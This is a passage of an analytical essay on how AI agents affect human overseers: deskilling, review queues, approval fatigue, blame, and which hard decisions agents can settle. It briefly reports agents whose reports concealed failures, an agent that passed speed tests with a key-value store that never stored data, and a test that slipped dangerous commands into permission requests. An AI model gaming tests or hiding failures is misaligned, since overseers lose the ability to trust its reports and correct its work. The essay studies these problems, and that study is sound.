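Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase. The result for the experienced doctors is stronger evidence against such a loss.

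Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both findings could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors may search less actively while they are used to having help, and recover once it is permanently gone. This would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill. It would still be a problem for people overseeing AI agents, because someone who takes over from an agent is like the Polish doctors in that they will have its help again on the next case.

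Other research gives little reason to expect a lasting loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in detection without the software, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called "a reassuring signal". Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with the software did better in later colonoscopies, although they studied only six doctors. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one, although people often state deskilling as a fact.

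### Overseers of AI agents

For AI agents, Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society make the boldest version of the claim. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who delegates work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and doubt a first answer. Checking the agent requires these same abilities, so the person gets worse at checking and falls back on shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

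Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and simple plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

This position paper argues for a view and reports no new experiment. Much of the evidence it cites comes from people using chatbots, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, and from programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. This evidence makes the argument plausible but doesn't establish that overseeing agents for months makes people worse at it. The paper presents the feedback loop as a potential risk.

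They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it concerns context more than skill, and the evidence on context is better. In the Taobao trial, the chats that workers took over because the agent couldn't handle them ran longer. The workers had missed the beginning of these conversations, but they had not had time to forget how to do their job.

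People can lose confidence as well as skill. *Cockpit Automation*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes pilots who fully trust themselves to control the aircraft only when all the automation is on. They are reluctant to turn any of it off, even when something abnormal happens. Such a pilot may still be able to fly by hand but will put off deciding to.

### Difficulties that automation creates

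Some hard cases exist only because of the automation. Suppose an autopilot holds an aircraft's wings level while fuel drains from one side. The crew see steady flight until the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct and disconnects. They then suddenly have to control a badly unbalanced aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault this way until it is too late to correct.

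Rayo and colleagues looked for such problems in 2025 by re-analysing 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They traced how the automation, the crew's understanding of it and the real situation diverged, and how the crew realigned them. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists their findings. Automated systems sometimes counteracted or overruled pilots who were trying to fix a problem. One system could hide another's fault, or compensate for it until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was even harder to recover from. Systems meant to catch failures also missed faults, which delayed the crew's diagnosis, and raised false alarms, which could lead the crew to respond with the wrong action.

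Crews also had to manage the automation. It wasn't always clear which system or person was in charge of a function, and settings could change without the crew noticing. The automation sometimes returned control to the pilots late and abruptly. A malfunction could speed up the work, or occur during a busy phase of flight when the crew had little time to work out what was wrong. No amount of practice at flying by hand would prepare a pilot for all of this, because much of the difficulty lies in understanding the machines.

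This is good evidence that new difficulty exists and takes these forms. It can't show how common the problem is, because Rayo and colleagues chose flights on which something had gone wrong. The same systems may have made thousands of other flights easier, and Rayo and colleagues say in their title that automation "helped and hindered". Unlike an autopilot, an AI agent can explain in plain language what it did, which should make some faults easier to diagnose. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and an overseer who believes such a report is worse off than one with no report.

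### Whether the fault lies with people

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to focusing on human weaknesses, such as the boredom, forgetting and slow reactions that Bainbridge's ironies can seem to list. They argue that human factors, the discipline that studies how people work with machines, has treated variation in human performance as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures, design and automation. In their view these remedies are ironies too. Designers never fully know how people do the work, and the resulting systems function only because people adapt to fill the gaps. Sticking to procedure in an unusual situation can be more dangerous than departing from it.

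They give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal accidents after software that pilots didn't know about pushed the nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots who already flew earlier 737s needed no training for the new model. The pilots struggled because they faced a new difficulty without the information they needed, not because their skills had grown rusty. Some people still blamed them afterwards.

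The critique is a little unfair when applied to Bainbridge, who listed designers' errors as a major source of trouble and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The critique is also conceptual, and people's ability to adapt doesn't stop their skills from fading. But Hollnagel and Dekker are right that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the substitution myth. The insurance example relies on that myth too, because it treats the hard claims as unaffected when the easy ones disappear. A clerk who no longer sees ordinary claims may gradually forget what they look like and lose the ability to notice an odd one.

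### When lost skill matters

Losing a skill would matter little if the machine did the job better. Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London, also responding to the Polish study, summed up one side of that argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The Polish figures don't support this argument, because the doctors' detection rate was no higher with the software on than before it arrived. But it would be a good argument if the machine were reliable enough.

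How reliable an agent must be depends on the share of hard cases it handles. Suppose people in regular practice get 10 of every 100 hard cases wrong, people out of practice get 30 wrong, and the agent gets 2 wrong.

| Hard cases the agent takes, out of 100 | Agent's errors | People's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| 90 | 1.8 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

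With these invented numbers, lost skill does the most damage when the agent is good enough to deprive people of practice but still leaves them many of the hard cases. Total errors fall below the original 10 only when the agent takes more than about 71 of the 100 cases. Beyond that point customers are better off, but the people who decide the remaining cases may not be. When the agent takes 90 cases, people get nearly a third of their decisions wrong, and they may be blamed for it.

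The agent may also stop working. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire warned in the Science Media Centre responses that a cyberattack or a compromised IT system could suddenly leave health professionals without the AI they were used to. In the example, people who were out of practice would then face all 100 hard cases and get 30 wrong. But the agent would have to be down about one day in five before the extra errors cancelled the gain. This calculation treats all errors alike, which may be reasonable for insurance claims. In a cockpit or a chemical plant, a single failure that reaches an unpractised operator can kill many people, so the operator's skill is worth preserving even if nobody needs it for years.

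## Whether the decisions fall on fewer people with less time

Operators need time to use their skill, and the fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that the decisions AI agents leave behind fall to fewer people, with less time for each case. Experienced software developers do seem to spend more time checking other people's work, but the measured increase is modest. There is stronger evidence that people who must approve a great many of an agent's actions stop checking them properly.

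### How decisions concentrate

A staff cut is the obvious reason for decisions to fall on fewer people, as in the example office that went from ten people to four. But decisions can also pile up on a few people in a company that is hiring. Many organisations let almost anyone start a piece of work but only a few people approve it. A bank may have 200 staff who can prepare a loan and five who can sign a large one. If an agent lets the 200 prepare twice as many large loans, the five have twice as many to consider. The bank restricted the power to sign for a reason, so it will hesitate to give it to more people.

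Expertise is scarce because it takes years to acquire. A junior engineer with an agent might produce a foundation design in an afternoon, but the firm may still have only two people who can tell whether the design's assumptions suit the soil.

Hard decisions fall on fewer people with less time only where the work that needs approval grows faster than the capacity to approve it. An employer can keep its staff and give each person fewer cases, authorize more people to approve work, or have software do part of the checking. An agent may also help a junior engineer find a mistake in a design, so that a senior engineer doesn't have to.

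### Why a queue can grow so quickly

Suppose a single reviewer checks what an agent produces. Items arrive at random moments, and the time each review takes also varies at random (in the standard model, arrivals follow a Poisson process and review times an exponential distribution). Let ρ be the share of time that the reviewer is busy. The probability that a new item finds n others ahead of it, counting the one under review, is then (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number ahead works out at ρ/(1 − ρ). Each of those takes one review on average, so this is also the average wait:

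Average wait, in reviews = ρ / (1 − ρ)

If a review takes 12 minutes on average, 40 items would fill an eight-hour day.

| Items a day | Share of time busy | Average wait, in reviews | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 32 | 80% | 4 | 48 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 38 | 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

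Increasing the load by 19%, from 32 items a day to 38, makes the wait nearly five times as long. The reviewer uses spare time to clear the queue after several items arrive together, and the six extra items take up three quarters of that time. At 40 items a day, the reviewer has no spare time and the queue has no stable length. At 44, the queue grows by about four items a day. This is called saturation, when demands arrive faster than people can deal with them.

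These are long-run averages. At 95% the queue can take weeks to build up, so a manager who tries an agent for a few days may see nothing wrong.

If review times have a different spread from the one assumed in the table, the wait is the table's figure multiplied by (1 + C²)/2, where C is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their average. If every review took exactly 12 minutes, C would be 0 and the wait would be half the table's figure. If a few very hard cases raised C to 2, the wait would be two and a half times the table's figure, because easy items would have to wait behind the hard ones. Agents that work overnight and deliver everything at once in the morning would also lengthen the wait.

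When a single reviewer is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 3 hours 48 minutes. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes a patient or a customer goes without an answer until the next day. If a second reviewer shares the queue, each is busy 47.5% of the time and the average wait drops to about 3½ minutes. Removing one of them to save money would bring back the wait of nearly four hours, even though each is idle for more than half the day.

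The remaining option is for the reviewer to look less closely. If the reviewer spends 10 minutes on each item instead of 12, the average wait falls to 38 minutes. This change needs no approval or extra money, and nobody will notice it unless something goes wrong, so it is probably the most common response. An organisation that tracks only waiting times would count it as an improvement.

### Reviewers in open-source software

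*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether review falls on fewer people in practice when programmers use GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, but its core developers usually review the change before it is added. GitHub gave selected users access to Copilot in June 2021 and at first endorsed it for only five programming languages. The study compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with projects in seven others, over roughly the year before and the year after.

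Projects in the endorsed languages received more code, and contributors had to revise their submissions 2.4% more to meet the projects' standards. The core developers, the quarter of contributors who had been most active beforehand, reviewed 6.5% more submissions and made 19% fewer commits (saved changes to the code). The contributors who had previously done the least made 43.5% more commits.

The 19% fall in commits is less certain than it seems, which weakens what looks like a clear case of relocation. People selected for being unusually active tend to be less active the following year, whatever else happens. The main model has no separate term for how core developers in the other seven languages changed over the same period, so some of the fall may reflect this tendency. The same effect, working in the opposite direction, could inflate the 43.5%. The rise in reviewing is more convincing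 because it goes against the tendency. But 6.5% more reviews would hardly take up all the time freed by 19% fewer commits, unless each review also became much longer.

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, GitHub gave Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) its own records of Copilot use in 2021 and 2022, whereas Xu and colleagues had to infer use from the programming language. Projects that used Copilot received 5.9% more code contributions, and the time needed to integrate a contribution rose by 8%. More developers joined the discussions of the code, and each participated more. So the extra work was spread over more people, but each still had more to do than before.

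The projects still merged more contributions on time than they would have without Copilot. Core developers' own contributions also grew more than those of peripheral developers, which is hard to reconcile with a 19% fall. Projects chose whether to use Copilot, and those that did may have differed in ways the statistical methods missed. Both studies found more reviewing or discussion, but their results differ on whether this displaced the experts' own work.

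Both also describe a tool that completed a programmer's code as they typed. An agent can write and submit an entire change, so the volume of code that reaches reviewers may have grown far more since then. In January 2026, the open-source project cURL stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports overwhelmed its reviewers.

### When less experienced workers need less help

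AI may instead relieve experts by making other people better at the job. Song and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found larger productivity gains among less skilled workers than highly skilled ones. In the best-known example, *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support staff as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, staff resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced staff worked faster and better, while the most experienced worked slightly faster but slightly less well.

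Customers also became less likely to ask for a manager. This is close to a direct test of the fourth premise, because a request for a manager passes a difficult case to someone with more authority. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, the kind that would otherwise go to an experienced colleague. New employees have seldom met these problems, but the assistant had enough examples to learn from.

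The support staff could finish a case themselves, whereas a newcomer to an open-source project can only submit work for someone else to judge. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. If a hospital gives junior doctors an agent but still requires a consultant to countersign every plan, the consultants' queue will probably grow. If the agent makes the juniors good enough to settle some cases without a countersignature, and the hospital lets them, the queue will probably shrink.

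### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask for permission before each action by default. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions were probably safe, so that figure alone proves little. But when the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, so they were evidently willing to object when they had something worth reading.

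Anthropic tested whether people noticed a dangerous request. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. In "auto mode", a separate AI classifier checks each action so the user doesn't have to, and it blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

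Using the testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have got past both. Someone who sees only a few requests might read them more carefully, but a refusal rate of 17% early in a session doesn't suggest a great improvement.

Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. Programmers may be more careful with a system they will have to repair. But auto mode also did better in Anthropic's analysis of real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

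Automating these approvals saves users work and spares them much of the blame, since they no longer have to authorise each command. Few of the requests were hard decisions, so the burden falls less than the number of clicks does. Some of the work reappears later. Among business customers, people who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review. They may already have been more productive, but if the whole increase reached the reviewer who handled 32 items a day, the total would rise to 40 and leave no spare time.

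Experienced users had been moving away from step-by-step approval before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving every step and instead intervening when something goes wrong.

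That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. About a third of them supplied missing technical context or corrections. Others happened because the agent was too slow or the user already had what they needed. The agent also hands decisions back without being interrupted. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which may well be a hard decision.

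Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. If sessions stayed equally demanding, the burden per session fell by about 39%. But someone who ran 64% more sessions as a result would intervene as many times in total as before.

### "AI brain fry"

Running many sessions at once may also cause mental fatigue. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The consultancy asked them whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity" (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said yes.

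Overseeing agents was the strongest driver of brain fry. Workers with heavy oversight duties reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*. Workers felt most productive using three AI tools at once and less productive using more than four. Search Engine Journal adds that people with brain fry scored 33% higher on decision fatigue and 39% higher on major errors.

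All of these figures come from the workers' own reports. The question also presupposes what caused the fatigue, and people with overloaded jobs may both use more AI tools and make more mistakes. Boston Consulting Group sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in the subject, though it would not obviously benefit from an alarming result.

The differences between jobs don't fit well with the claim that agents concentrate hard decisions on fewer people. ITPro reports that the survey found brain fry among 26% of marketing staff and 18% of software developers, but only around 9% of managers and leaders and 6% of staff in legal departments. If agents were pushing hard decisions up to the few people with authority, managers and lawyers should be among the worst affected. Their lower rates may, however, reflect that they were overseeing fewer agents at the time.

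People who used AI to replace routine tasks had 15% lower burnout scores, but no less mental fatigue. Burnout here means emotional exhaustion, so the result fits the case of the insurance clerk whose agent handles the easy claims and leaves the hard ones.

### Who takes the blame

The blame for a bad decision can fall on someone who had little control over the outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the human operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

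One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system. The automatic systems shut the reactor down, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

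Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it found systemic problems at the plant, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse. But they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room, and managers who knew about the clogged filters that set off the accident had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

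In a newer example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and brought no criminal case against Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, so the driver bore some blame. But Bainbridge's evidence suggests that people are bad at long, uneventful monitoring, which is what the job required.

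Elish chose accidents that had attracted heavy press coverage, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced. But it's easy to see how the reviewer in the queue example could be blamed for cutting each check from 12 minutes to 10, since the reviewer will have signed the item that goes wrong and the manager who raised the agent's output won't have signed anything.

Laws can reinforce this pattern. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Others insist on human discretion, or require "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for high-impact decisions based on facial recognition.

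Green objects that nearly all of these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, while most of the research suggests they can't do so reliably. The requirement may then do harm by giving an agency permission to use a bad algorithm. The agency and the vendor can blame the human who made the final decision, often a junior official. The research Green drew on mostly concerned simpler tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that the problem persists with AI agents.

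Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after democratic approval. This puts more of the responsibility on the people who choose the system. It would also be slow, and each time a vendor updated its model, the agency would have to decide how much of the evidence to gather again.

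Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, avoid over-trusting it, and override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

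Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can do it at each decision. Under the Act, the article was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

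There is still a good case for keeping a named human responsible. Someone whose job or professional licence depends on the result has a reason to hesitate before approving it. If an agent wrongly closes a customer's bank account, the customer needs a person with the power to reopen it. Without such a person, the account can stay closed while the vendor blames the way the bank configured the agent and the bank blames the vendor's model.

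These benefits depend on the person held responsible having control over what they answer for. The reviewer in the example controls only how closely to look at each item, while the manager controls how much the agent produces and how many people check it. It would be fair to hold the reviewer responsible for missing a mistake that a careful person would have caught in 12 minutes, and to hold the manager responsible if the mistake was missed because nobody had 12 minutes to check the item.

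## Whether AI agents can take the hard decisions themselves

An agent that could settle the items correctly would spare the reviewer most of those 12-minute checks. The fifth premise of the pessimistic argument is that agents lack either the ability or the authority to do this. The claim about ability is weak now that AI systems beat doctors on some very difficult diagnoses and finish research tasks that would take a skilled person half a day. The claim about authority is stronger, because some decisions stay hard however much anyone knows, and somebody has to decide beforehand what an agent may settle.

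### Difficult diagnoses

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that directs language models through a medical diagnosis. The cases came from 304 case conferences in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which doctors discuss patients with puzzling illnesses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a simulation in which a doctor or AI system chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases information from it.

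MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of these cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Nobody could have written rules for diagnosing these 304 patients, so Bainbridge's premise that designers automate only what they can specify no longer holds for diagnosis.

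The simulation was still easier than hospital practice. Every case had eventually been diagnosed, whereas a doctor may have to treat a patient whose illness nobody ever identifies. The Gatekeeper can report a test result at once, but a hospital scan may take until the next day, and a real patient may be unconscious or forget to mention a symptom. The journal's cases are also unusual, so a system that does well on them might look for rare diseases in patients with common ones. The emergency cases partly address this concern. EconoTimes adds that Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and that the simulation did not measure treatment or patients' outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently.

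Even if the scores carried over to real patients, it isn't obvious what the doctor should do. In 100 such cases the system would get 17 wrong, and nobody would know which 17. A doctor who always went with their own answer would lower accuracy from 83% to 36%. Checking a proposed diagnosis is usually easier than finding one, so a careful doctor might catch some of the 17 errors without rejecting many of the 83 correct diagnoses.

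The usual remedy is for the system to hand the doctor the cases it is least sure of. If it hands over 30 cases, including 12 of its 17 errors, its own answer would still have been right in 18 of the 30, or 60%, well above the physicians' average. Handing over these cases helps the patient only if the doctor can add something, perhaps by examining the patient or talking to the family. Otherwise it adds to the doctor's burden and makes the diagnosis worse.

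### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, working without human help, completed 46% of live research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. They may have learned to hand over tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate the improvement, or become more willing to hand over harder ones, which would hide some of it.

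The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. Agents succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, more than the 21% (0.46 × 0.46) expected if every two-to-four-hour stretch of work had an independent 46% chance of success. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

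An agent can also do nearly all the work on a task and still leave the decision to a person. In an Anthropic example from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in the six months before September had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was a small part of what agents did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

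Some of those decisions may not stay with people for long. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgment, and they said humans had come up with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra, a recent model. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to generate key insights for Astra's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. Choosing a research direction is hard mainly because nobody knows what will work, and a more capable agent could guess better. Deciding whether to deploy a powerful model is partly a different problem, because the people who gain from it may not be the ones who bear the risk.

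### Decisions that more knowledge doesn't settle

A diagnosis is hard because the doctor lacks information or skill. Other decisions, such as which of two patients gets a hospital's last intensive-care bed, stay hard even when everyone agrees on the facts, because the people deciding have conflicting goals.

| | Survival with the bed | Survival without it | Gain in chance of survival | Years left if they survive | Expected years gained |
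|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, aged 70 | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 10 | 5 |
| Patient B, aged 35 | 45% | 15% | 30 points | 40 | 12 |

Giving the bed to A saves more lives on average, and giving it to B saves more years of life. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel et al., 2020) recommends pursuing both aims, which is sensible guidance but doesn't settle a case like this one, where the aims favor different patients.

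Better prediction helps with some of these conflicts. If an AI system found that A had a 75% chance of surviving without the bed, A would gain only 5 percentage points and half a year from it. B would then gain more on both measures, and the conflict would have come from a bad estimate. But if the system found that B's chance with the bed was 50% instead of 45%, the doctors would have a better estimate but be no closer to a decision.

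Prediction can create a hard decision. Emanuel and colleagues recommended choosing at random between patients with similar prognoses. Doctors can do this with a clear conscience when they can't tell whose prognosis is better. Once a system puts the two patients' chances at 52% and 50%, somebody has to decide whether a difference of two percentage points justifies abandoning random selection.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such choices stay hard because two options can be "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good. Part of the argument is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. Suppose neither patient has the better claim to the bed. If their claims were exactly equal, raising A's chance of survival from 80% to 81% would tip the decision to A. Most people would still feel torn, so the claims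 were never equal. Chang argues that the options are still comparable, which is why choosing between them doesn't feel like comparing things with nothing in common.

Chang argues that in a hard choice, the options themselves don't give a person enough reason to pick one, but the person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. Someone torn between law and music can commit to music and become a person for whom it is the right career. This works less well for the bed, because a doctor can't commit two strangers to a view about the value of youth. A hospital or a public body that answers to the people affected might be able to, if anyone can. An agent might weigh the considerations as carefully as any doctor and still lack the standing to make that commitment for others.

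Chang's account is contested. John Broome has argued that in such cases it is vague which option is better. Other philosophers think that a precise ranking exists but people don't know it, in which case a sufficiently wise machine might find it. Even then, no later evidence could confirm that the machine was right. Microsoft could score MAI-DxO against the diseases the patients turned out to have, but nothing that happens to A or B afterwards will show which of them should have had the bed. Nobody can therefore measure from outcomes alone what share of hard value conflicts an agent settles acceptably, which has to mean acceptably to the people who live with the decision.

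This doesn't show that the doctor should decide. Medical training gives a doctor no special insight into how to weigh a life against years of life. During the pandemic, Robert Truog, Christine Mitchell and George Daley recommended in *The Toughest Triage* (2020) that a committee ration ventilators, partly to protect the doctors and nurses at the bedside from the distress of choosing. This deliberately relocates the burden to people with more time and less attachment to either patient.

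### Literal-minded machines

Woods gave another reason to keep decisions with people, which he called Norbert's Contrast after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are sensitive to context and "have a stake in outcomes". Woods added that both tend to revert to these traits unless somebody keeps working to prevent it.

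Agents built on language models can usually work out what a vague request means, so literal-mindedness is much less of a problem than it was in 2002. But it can return when an agent has a target to hit. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test. But the tests used predictable values, and nobody had thought to specify that the store must keep the data people put into it, so the agent had written code that regenerated each value on request and never stored anything.

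Agents are also less cut off from the world, since they can search live records and run their own tests. How much context they have depends on what their owners connect them to. In a Danish study of chest X-rays, the commercial software's mistakes were more serious, on average, than those of radiologists. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that the lead author, Louis Lind Plesner, thought this was probably because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's clinical situation and the software didn't. A hospital could give a newer system the patient's notes as well as the image.

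The argument about stakes has held up best over time. An agent can't lose its licence or have to face the patient's family. A person with something to lose shares the consequences of a mistake with the people affected, and a more accurate agent doesn't replace that. Having something to lose doesn't always improve a decision, though, since a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order tests that the patient doesn't need.

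Woods overestimated people's sensitivity to context. In Anthropic's experiment, testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands even though the context they needed was on the screen. Using context takes time and attention, so an overloaded overseer may be no more sensitive to it than a machine was in 2002.

### Decisions made in advance

Before an AI agent decides any cases, someone has to choose which ones it may take and how confident it must be to decide them. These choices are also hard, and people make them months before the cases arise.

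The Danish study shows what such a decision involves. Radiology departments see many normal chest X-rays, and software could report some of them without a radiologist. The department must first choose the software's sensitivity, which is the share of abnormal images that it correctly flags. Plesner and colleagues tested thresholds between 98% and 99.9% on images from 1,961 patients, of which 1,231 were abnormal and 730 normal. The rates that RSNA reports imply roughly these numbers:

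| Sensitivity | Normal images the software reports | Abnormal images it misses | Images left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 385 | 25 | 1,551 |
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 1,781 |

With the looser threshold instead of the stricter one, radiologists would read 206 fewer normal images, but the software would miss about 24 more abnormalities, or one for about every nine normal images spared. Many of these misses would be harmless, and radiologists miss things too. The software missed critical findings no more often than the original radiology reports did. But its mistakes were worse on average, so Plesner concluded that software that reports on its own has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to avoid lowering the standard of care.

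Calculation alone can't determine which row is right. Someone has to judge how many saved hours of a radiologist's time would justify one missed tumour, and the answer depends on what the radiologists would do with those hours. A department that accepts the vendor's default setting makes this judgment without noticing. The MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast screening also relied on a threshold, which determined how many radiologists read each scan.

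Utah faced a similar question in October 2026, when it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Supervision loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

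The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments applied to the skin, which rules out isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. Most of the remaining decisions are easy to reverse, so the pilot relieves doctors of a good deal of work but few hard decisions. Whoever drew up the list and chose the numbers 100 and 500 made the hardest decisions.

Those numbers limit what the pilot can reveal. If the physician finds no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If there are none among the first 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Both figures are upper limits at 95% confidence and assume that the physician would notice every error. That level of certainty may be good enough for skin creams, but a state that wanted to do the same with blood thinners would need results from far more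 patients before it relaxed the checks, and would have to decide how many more.

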